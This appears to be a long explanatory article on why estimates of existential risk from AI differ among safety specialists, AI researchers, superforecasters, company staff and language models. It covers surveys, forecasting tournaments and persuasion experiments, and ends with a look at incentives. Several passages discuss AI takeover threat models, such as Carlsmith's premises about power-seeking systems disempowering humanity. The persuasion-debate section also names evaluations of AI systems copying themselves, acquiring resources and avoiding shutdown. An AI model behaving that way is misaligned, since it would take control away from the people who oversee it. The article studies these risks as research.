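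The answers about resources were less predictable. When asked where the field should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 respondents chose scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most closely associated with high estimates of doom. Only 15% put technical AI safety research among the three areas that most needed significantly more resources.

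The question was about extra resources, so attendees could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still favour other dangers they thought got too little attention. Their answers therefore may not show whether they inflated the risk to protect their own funding, though we might expect people doing that to ask for more money for work on misaligned AI. One critic pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which case more for one cause meant less for another.

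The organizers warned that the sample probably leans towards "people who have already concluded that these risks warrant dedicated attention". They also acknowledged that publishing only the answers of people who consented adds sampling bias. Attendees who gave extreme figures might have been less willing to consent than others, or more willing, and we can't determine which from the published data.

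Commenters on the results, at least one of whom had attended, raised a narrower complaint about the invitations. One argued that the organizers had drawn heavily on people who share the outlook of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible) and of the Berkeley and Oxford offices where many of its AI specialists work. The critic guessed that the people invited represented roughly 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic also described an "echo chamber" in which organizers invite people partly because they agree with a set of ideas, give them memos by central figures who hold those ideas, and then report the poll as the view of the field's leaders.

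An organizer accepted that the event had a particular focus but disputed how much the memos mattered. Attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. The memos the critic had in mind promoted work on human takeover, so they are more likely to have affected the answers about money than those about the probability of extinction.

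A second critic listed five schools of thought outside the favored cluster: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of safety, and people with the outlook common at Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these had been decently represented.

More people from MIRI or the pause campaign would presumably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. The objection is a good reason not to call 25% the view of "AI safety leaders" in general, but it does not show whether a fairer invitation list would have raised or lowered the number.

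### Differences between organizations

The clearest evidence on differences within the safety field is a five-year-old survey. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The recipients included MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people (38%) replied.

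Bensinger asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely the same loss was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The table gives the answers to the second question by employer.

| Employer | People | Median | Mean |
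|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| All other named employers | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| None given | 17 | 35% | 45% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 40% |

OpenAI's respondents had a median of 26% and a mean of 21%, but those 22 people were split among four organizations, including OpenAI, an average of five or six each. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer. The 17 people who left the employer question blank could have worked anywhere, including MIRI. With groups this small, one more respondent could have noticeably changed an organization's figure.

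Even so, the difference between MIRI and other safety specialists is large. MIRI's 70% has 6.6 times the odds of the others' 26%, and the summit's 25% has 6.3 times the odds of ESPAI's 5%. Five people at MIRI therefore differed from other safety specialists by about as much as the summit's attendees differed from AI researchers in general.

This complicates the claim that worried people are more likely to enter AI safety, because everyone in Bensinger's sample had already entered the field. The most pessimistic may then have chosen to work at MIRI, which is known for its pessimism. Colleagues there may also have persuaded each other, or known of problems that people elsewhere had missed. The five MIRI respondents raised the overall mean from about 35% to 40%.

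In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI and four other organizations would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017 and that he should have hedged more. Someone at the most worried organization may overestimate how worried everyone else is.

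Bensinger also warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that knowing his views might have influenced their answers. He checked whether his MIRI colleagues had been especially likely to respond. They made up about 15% of the people he asked and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so any excess was small.

A survey from the previous year shows how much a questionnaire can affect estimates. It went to several of the same organizations and to a wider set of research groups, and 75 people replied. Their median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and their mean was 23%. The median was a third of the one for Bensinger's second question, even though this survey's question included deliberate misuse of AI, which his left out and which should, if anything, have made the answers higher.

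Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in that survey worked at MIRI, but the small number of MIRI staff can't explain the whole gap, because the median in Bensinger's survey was 26% among respondents who named other employers. Bensinger pointed to the format, since his survey had a blank box while the other offered a list of 33 probabilities, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents might well have concluded from the list that low answers were normal. The other survey was also aimed specifically at people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk, and it may have reached more people who worked mainly on something other than AI.

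Respondents to Bensinger's survey also interpreted his wording differently. One answered 50% to the second question but added that the answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. Readers later disagreed about what "drastically less" meant. Bensinger was willing to count losing a tenth of the future's potential value, while others took the phrase to mean losing most of it. A threefold difference between two groups in the first table could therefore come entirely from the questions.

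### Anthropic's survey of its staff

In August 2026 Anthropic polled a far larger group of staff at an AI company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff with US adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff from every department and 10,980 US adults.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about the near future. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

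The poll covered five topics, none of them catastrophe: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. Unemployment was the closest of these to a harm. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Working at Anthropic does not seem to make people complacent about unemployment, which is a much less severe harm than extinction.

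The two groups' answers may not be directly comparable. Anthropic weighted the public's answers to match the US population but left the staff's unweighted. The 1,334 employees who responded may not represent the company if many of their colleagues ignored the poll and hold different views. Members of the public could also choose "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded them.

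The gap of 52 percentage points could easily arise from self-selection, because people who expect little from AI have less reason to join a company that builds it. It could also come from experience with AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% reported that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff may have better tools, more skill with them, or work better suited to AI, and they may also judge their own product generously.

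People who expect rapid AI progress also do not necessarily think the risk is low. An engineer who expects AI to do Nobel-level science by 2030 might conclude that people will soon lose control of it, or that AI will soon be able to solve the safety problem. In the University College London survey, though, AI researchers were much less likely than the UK public to think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, which suggests that people who are enthusiastic about AI are often less worried about harm. Anthropic would need to ask its staff directly to find out whether this is true of them. If it used ESPAI's question about extinction-level outcomes, it could compare their answers with those of 1,321 researchers.

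### Estimates from language models

Surveying language models might seem to avoid selection effects, because models don't choose careers or decide whether to open a survey invitation. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's question verbatim, five times at each reasoning setting a model offered, and averaged the results.

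The models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, ahead of competitive pressure, organizational failure and malicious use.

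The 241 results are far from independent judgments. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which may include ESPAI's question and its published results, and then adjust the models' behavior in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. The standard error of the mean would be only 0.3 percentage points if the results were independent, so that figure understates the uncertainty.

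Language models learn about AI risk from text written by a selected group of people. Suppose that 20 people in a population of 100 are worried about AI and write ten articles each about it, while the other 80 write 40 articles in total. The worried people are 20% of the population but write 83% of the articles. A model trained on those articles would learn mostly from worried people, even though it had no prior concern itself. People who consider the risk negligible rarely write about it, so some imbalance of this kind is likely.

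Still, the models' 10% is not necessarily too high. The training text also includes company statements and cautious expert reports, whose writers may have been reluctant to say how worried they were. The companies that adjust the models' behavior have a commercial interest in how they answer questions about danger, and might prefer a figure that sounds neither alarming nor dismissive. The models' estimate reflects biases from both the text and the training, and those biases point in different directions.

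More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the fitted estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million units of input text to 13.2% at $16. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate, although it raised the top of the range the models gave as plausible, so the trend may not mean that better reasoning leads to higher estimates. Expensive models may instead reproduce the published debate more faithfully, and price is only a rough measure of ability.

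Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. The standard deviation fell from 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 to 3.4 among later ones. Growing self-knowledge or increasingly overlapping training data could explain this convergence. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether the 10% figure persists. If it did, copying those estimates could not explain it, though the models would still have learned from the arguments behind them.

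### What a gap between groups can show

The difference between two groups' estimates is the same whatever the true risk is, as is the selection gap in the entry model. The summit's 25% and ESPAI's 5% would both be too high if the risk were 1%, and both too low if it were 50%.

When two groups give different answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same year, and the odds for the experts' median of 3% are about eight times the odds for the superforecasters' 0.38%. At least one median must therefore have the odds wrong by a factor of at least 2.8 (roughly the square root of eight), and by more unless the true probability is roughly 1.1%, midway between the two in ratio terms. The same calculation would be misleading for the summit and the superforecasters, because their questions covered different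 outcomes and AI had advanced so much between the surveys.

Four explanations would each lead safety specialists to give higher figures than superforecasters, AI researchers, or both. All four could be partly true, but they call for corrections in opposite directions. If worry draws people into safety work, their estimates are too high and the lower figures are better. If enthusiasm draws people into AI research, ESPAI's median is too low. Safety specialists may know more about how AI systems fail, in which case the summit's figure deserves the most weight. Or superforecasters may be better at handling small probabilities, which would favor their figure of 0.38%.

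In the tournament, nuclear specialists also gave a much higher median probability of extinction by nuclear war than superforecasters did. The culture of AI safety alone therefore can't explain why specialists tend to give higher estimates for their own hazard. Worry may draw people into studying nuclear war too, specialists may know of dangers that generalists overlook, or superforecasters may be too quick to dismiss unprecedented disasters.

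In ESPAI, researchers in industry and academia both gave a median estimate of 5%. If commercial interest strongly lowered estimates, the industry figure should be lower, so this is modest evidence against a large effect of employment in industry as a whole. It is little evidence about the few companies that build the most advanced systems. Commercial interest could also be lowering estimates in industry while people who believe AI is powerful, and therefore dangerous, are more likely to take jobs there, so that the two effects offset each other.

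Separating these explanations would take repeated estimates from the same people as they learn more, ideally people who did not choose the subject themselves.

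## Experiments in which people study the arguments

People who know more about AI risk tend to give higher estimates of it, either because studying it worries them or because worried people are more likely to study it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some people to study AI risk and others to spend the same time on something else, then comparing their estimates. If the first group's estimates rose to the level common among safety researchers, learning could explain that level. If they hardly changed, the more likely explanation would be that people who are already worried choose to study the risk.

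Researchers seem never to have run this experiment at full length. Participants in the months-long studies often had settled views already, and the study that assigned readings at random gave people about five minutes to read them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022 and produced the medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. About 170 people took part, roughly half of them superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the others typically worked on existential risks in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and finally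 showed every team the other teams' forecasts and discussions. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage.

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organizers asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored them on how close they came, a method called reciprocal scoring. The organizers also gave prizes for good written rationales, according to Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute.

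Despite the money, the participants still disagreed at the end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few of them changed their minds, even among the most active. The final median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 2.13% among the superforecasters and 12% among the AI experts.

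Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions too far in the future for a wrong answer to embarrass them. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long term. The first finding is ambiguous, since someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive after 2030 would make the same forecasts. The overestimate is harder to explain unless worried people mostly talk to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found that the groups' short-term forecasts had nearly identical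 accuracy scores, so those forecasts do not favor either camp.

About 42% of the experts had already attended a meetup for effective altruism, a community concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending one meetup is a weak tie, and the 42% figure covers specialists in other hazards, such as nuclear war, as well as AI experts. But a minority that large can shift a median considerably. If the share were the same among the AI experts, and everyone with ties gave a higher estimate than everyone without, the AI experts' median would equal the 86th-percentile estimate among those without ties.

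Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters (51% versus 19%). One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks with strangers are probably more open to unorthodox ideas than most experts, and so more likely to accept a high estimate. This is a guess, but the experts' final median does leave out about half of the experts who began.

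Several participants thought the format was a poor way to change anyone's mind. One spent about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics, usually waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten most of the reasoning. Others missed being able to question assumptions on calls, or suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The tournament is therefore better evidence that written comments rarely persuade people than that the arguments themselves can't persuade them.

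A survey after the tournament suggests that doubts about whether human-level general AI would arrive by 2070 explain only part of the gap between the groups. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% when they were asked to assume that such AI arrived by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

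People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. A general sense that civilization is fragile would produce this pattern, unlike knowledge of how AI systems fail. Studying AI is unlikely to change that general sense much.

In the tournament, estimates were also lower among the people who were best at predicting others' answers. The median risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. If people who are better at predicting opinions also tend to be better at predicting events, this favors the low estimates. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing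 forecasts together.

### How examples of rare events changed the public's answers

Months of debate barely changed the estimates of the tournament's participants, but college graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing ten examples of probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 graduates and asked a follow-up question that began with the examples, which ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates' median for AI-caused extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, to 1 in 30 million, and their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

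The examples contained no information about AI, so a large shift in an estimate after reading something does not prove that the reader learned about the subject. The graduates may have only felt that extinction was very unlikely and written whatever number seemed to express that on the scale they were given. The follow-up also introduced the examples at the same time as it replaced percentages with "1 in X". A commenter proposed separating the two changes by repeating the "1 in X" question with more common events, such as a die landing on five.

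It is unclear how much this problem affects specialists. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem replied that a much smaller effect would still be enormous. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate by a factor of only a thousand, the result would be about 1 in 260,000. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

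### Eight weeks of debate between skeptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. For this project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who thought an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The worried group were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism.

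The participants read background material, debated in writing and on video calls, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | People | Median hours spent | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
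|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 11 | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 11 | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The skeptics' odds rose by a fifth and the worried experts' odds fell by a quarter, but the groups had started so far apart that this closed only 8% of the gap in log-odds. Even that overstates the effect of the debate. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. People chosen for extreme answers also tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again, because extreme answers are usually partly due to chance.

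Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was no evidence the participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours. If the skeptics' estimates had kept rising at the same rate, they would have taken about 2,500 hours to reach 25%. That is less than 18 months of full-time work, and many safety researchers have spent longer on the subject. However, the first hours of study usually change people's minds more than later ones, so there is little reason to expect that the estimates would have kept rising that fast.

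Despite their different estimates, the two groups gave similar answers to some related questions. Asked whether AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance and the median worried expert 88%. For a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the worried experts 40%. Much of the dispute was about speed. The worried experts' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

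These expectations came from more general beliefs. The skeptics observed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future, while the worried experts observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. Reading about AI training methods for a week would do little to change these beliefs.

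Both groups said that evidence could change their minds, but they expected little such evidence by 2030. One of the most useful questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to about 1% if evaluators found this, but they gave that only about a 1% chance. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between a skeptic and a worried expert from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

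Another useful question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks it was useful probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of new evidence. But deference to peers could also keep a group's estimates from changing, if each member waited for the others to change theirs first.

A commenter on the report argued that if clever people with no obvious reason for bias study a long argument for many hours and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably not good enough to justify high confidence. One of the study's participants replied that the institute had picked these skeptics because they disagreed. The commenter then pointed to the original tournament, whose superforecasters had not been picked for their views on AI and had not changed their estimates much either. That is a reasonable answer, although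 the tournament's discussion was much less thorough. The worried experts also spent eight weeks with skilled critics and mostly kept their estimates, which is some evidence against the idea that people hold high estimates only because they have never heard good objections.

The definition of catastrophe may have widened the gap. A commenter who expected AI systems to take control while leaving many people alive said the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they had in mind. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the worried experts. The skeptics' estimate was eight times higher for this milder outcome, a far bigger change than eight weeks of argument had produced.

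### Superforecasters review a detailed argument

In another exercise, superforecasters reviewed a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that divides the case for AI catastrophe into six premises, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment paid them to review the report and put a probability on each premise, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They first worked alone, later questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final revisions in May 2023. Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

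| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
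| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build AI that is hard to control. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. The gap in their overall estimates comes from the last three premises, about what happens next, which multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. Differences in technical knowledge about AI therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the gap, because whether a misbehaving system could overpower humanity depends at least as much on how governments, companies and armies would respond as on the technology.

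Carlsmith regards the final premise as partly ethical, because it concerns how bad it would be for AI systems to take power from humanity permanently. Forecasting skill helps little with that judgment. If the superforecasters had given this premise a probability of 95%, as he did, the product of their six answers would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The superforecasters' direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their estimates for each premise. Multiplying a chain of premises can give too low a figure if people forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of its getting out of control and causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, though over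 a much longer period. The same people's answers thus implied risks from 0.2% to at least 2.4% for similar dangers, depending on the question.

The exercise began with people's reviews of the report, so it can't show how much reading the report had changed their views. Carlsmith did not lower his own estimate much in response to the reviews. The written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He accepted that he should lower his estimate somewhat, because he would have become more confident if the superforecasters' estimates had been high.

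His third reason shows why people can reasonably change their minds very little after a long debate. If two people have already allowed for each other's disagreement, they learn almost nothing new by meeting again and finding that they still disagree. They should change their minds only if the other person's arguments turn out to be better or worse than they expected.

### A random reading and a public lecture

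Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to a proper experiment because it assigned readings at random. Field emailed 1,090 people and got responses from 111 AI experts, about 10%. Each respondent received one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED news story that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

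Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing final ratings would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after is more sensitive, but a real shift of a quarter of a point could easily have gone unnoticed. Five minutes is also very little time to change a professional's opinion, and the people who dropped out may have reacted differently from those who finished.

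The survey's evidence linking low concern to unfamiliarity with safety ideas comes from questions about particular terms. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

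Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. His data are consistent with this but provide little support for it. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Safety researchers alone could account for much of the correlation. They were about 9% of respondents, knew their own field's vocabulary, and gave the statement that these risks are overstated an average rating of 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among academics. Most of them came from a fellowship program in which Field had taken part. Testing whether knowledge matters among the other respondents would require an analysis that excludes safety researchers.

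The study of the Harvard event in March 2026 measured people's probabilities before and after they heard the arguments, but it had no comparison group. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

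The median answer rose from the 40% to 60% range to the 60% to 80% range, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean estimate rose by 12 percentage points among people who had known a little about the subject and by 3 points among those who had known a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up.

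An hour of argument can raise newcomers' estimates, but there was no later survey to check whether the change lasted. Some newcomers may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The pattern also suggests that repeated exposure has less and less effect, which would help explain why experienced people barely changed their estimates in the longer studies.

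The audience's answers before the talk are more informative about selection. People who knew a lot about AI risk did not start with noticeably higher estimates than people who knew little. But everyone in the room had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and someone who knew nothing about the subject and wasn't worried would probably have stayed at home. The study could therefore find no link between knowledge and worry among its audience even if there were a strong one in the general population.

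### Learning or selection

The longest debates changed people's estimates very little compared with the gaps between groups. This suggests that selection, including selection on general beliefs about how the world works, is a more likely cause of those gaps than a simple lack of information. If the skeptics had only been missing the main arguments, 80 hours should have raised their median well above 0.12%.

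But most people in the long studies had already encountered the arguments, and those who were easy to persuade may already have been persuaded. Learning the arguments could have a large effect when people first encounter them and almost none later. In that case, it would have helped create the gap even though longer study doesn't close it. The shifts among newcomers at Harvard fit this account, although social pressure could also have produced them.

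### Designing a decisive trial

A better trial would recruit people for a paid research project without telling them its subject. Graduate students in computer science, economics and statistics would be suitable, since many could follow the arguments without having a settled view. They would first estimate the risk from several hazards, including AI. The organizers would then assign them at random to study the case for a high risk from AI, the case for a low one, both cases, or an unrelated subject. Equally able advocates would need to prepare the two cases, because otherwise the trial would only measure which side had the better writers.

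Dropout would have to be low, which probably means paying people well and withholding much of the money until the end. The organizers should ask even those who stop studying for a final estimate, and count them in their original group. Participants should give their estimates privately, some as percentages and some as "1 in X", and again a year later.

A small trial could test the strongest claim about learning. Suppose opinions have the same spread as in the entry model, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and study raises a typical estimate from 2% to 12%. About a dozen people in each of two groups would usually be enough to detect that shift. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3.3% would take about 140 people in each group. At 80 hours per person and $50 an hour, the larger trial would cost about $1.1 million.

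The participants should also forecast whether specific AI developments will happen within a year or two. A bad argument can be as persuasive as a good one, so the organizers would need to check whether the people who studied AI risk also became better at predicting what AI systems would do.

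## Incentives and reticence among people who work on AI

People who gave private estimates in such a trial might, out of reticence, give a different number to a newspaper, a manager or a funder. Motivated reasoning can also bias estimates. An engineer at an AI company might come to believe that the risk is 5%, not 20%, because 5% is easier to live with. An anonymous survey would correct for reticence but not for motivated reasoning, because the engineer would sincerely answer 5%.

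Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, has admitted to motivated reasoning about its risks. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. The release of ChatGPT changed his mind. This is one person's memory, and people who change their minds often judge their former selves harshly, but it describes how a leading expert could give low estimates for years without hiding anything.

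### Shares, promotions and colleagues

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its initial public offering, gives an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share. At those prices, an employee with 50,000 shares would own stock worth $3.5 million to $3.9 million.

An employee with that much at stake has a reason not to call the company's product dangerous. Speaking out is more likely to lose them a promotion, or the goodwill of colleagues who have spent years on the project, than to lower the share price, because a single researcher's opinion will hardly move the value of a company that may be worth $2 trillion. The shares may matter more through motivated reasoning, since few people like to think that their fortune comes from something that could kill everyone.

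Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of money on its directors. As a public benefit corporation, it has to weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Trustees with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is unimpressed because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even a board free of financial influence would have little effect on whether an engineer admits in a meeting to a high estimate of catastrophe risk.

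### Careers that depend on the danger

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, thinks incentives raise estimates of the risk rather than lower them. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he described AI safety experts and risk researchers as "paid to be doomers". A safety researcher who decided that AI was harmless would need a new job, and an organization that exists to reduce the danger would have to close.

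Bengio now has incentives of this kind to believe the risk is high, whereas his earlier work gave him a reason to believe it was low. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. In the article where he admitted to motivated reasoning, he also wrote that LawZero and groups like it need more people and time.

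Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, rejects the financial explanation for that estimate. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Hubinger means the number and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. That is a good answer to the charge that Hubinger took up the subject for profit, but it doesn't rule out a subtler pressure. Someone who has spent ten years on a problem has a strong reason to keep believing it is serious.

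A career in safety doesn't obviously reward the highest possible estimate, though. Funders look for serious problems that their money can help solve. A 1% chance of human extinction would justify a lot of research, while a 99% chance might make research look futile. Career interest could therefore explain why a safety researcher resists an estimate of 0.01%, but it would be a weaker explanation for a choice between 5% and 25%.

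Good intentions can also distort research, even when no money is involved. In a 2010 paper on obesity research, Mark Cope and David Allison called this "white hat bias". They found that most later articles describing two trials on reducing sugary drink consumption overstated the results. The researchers who wrote those articles presumably thought they were helping public health. AI safety researchers who think they are helping to prevent extinction could feel a stronger temptation to overstate results, although nobody seems to have run a similar check on how they cite one another.

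### Fear as advertising, and as a case for regulation

AI companies might profit from their own warnings. Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023 that apocalyptic talk works as marketing, because a product that could end the world must be powerful enough to transform a customer's business. The people who accused Anthropic of "fear marketing" after Hubinger's post made the same argument.

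Another possible motive is to limit competition. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and were spreading fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt it. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation that year against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Such rules could plausibly favor large companies. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. A license that cost $10 million would take less than 0.01% of that, but it could put a small open-source developer out of business.

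Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which would make little sense if large companies were promoting the threat for their own benefit. Bengio objected that the companies' lobbying contradicted Ng's theory. According to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, he complained in 2024 that the big technology lobbies, including companies that develop the most advanced AI, were pushing governments and investors to reject any governance. Ng could answer that a company may oppose most rules and still welcome one that burdens its rivals.

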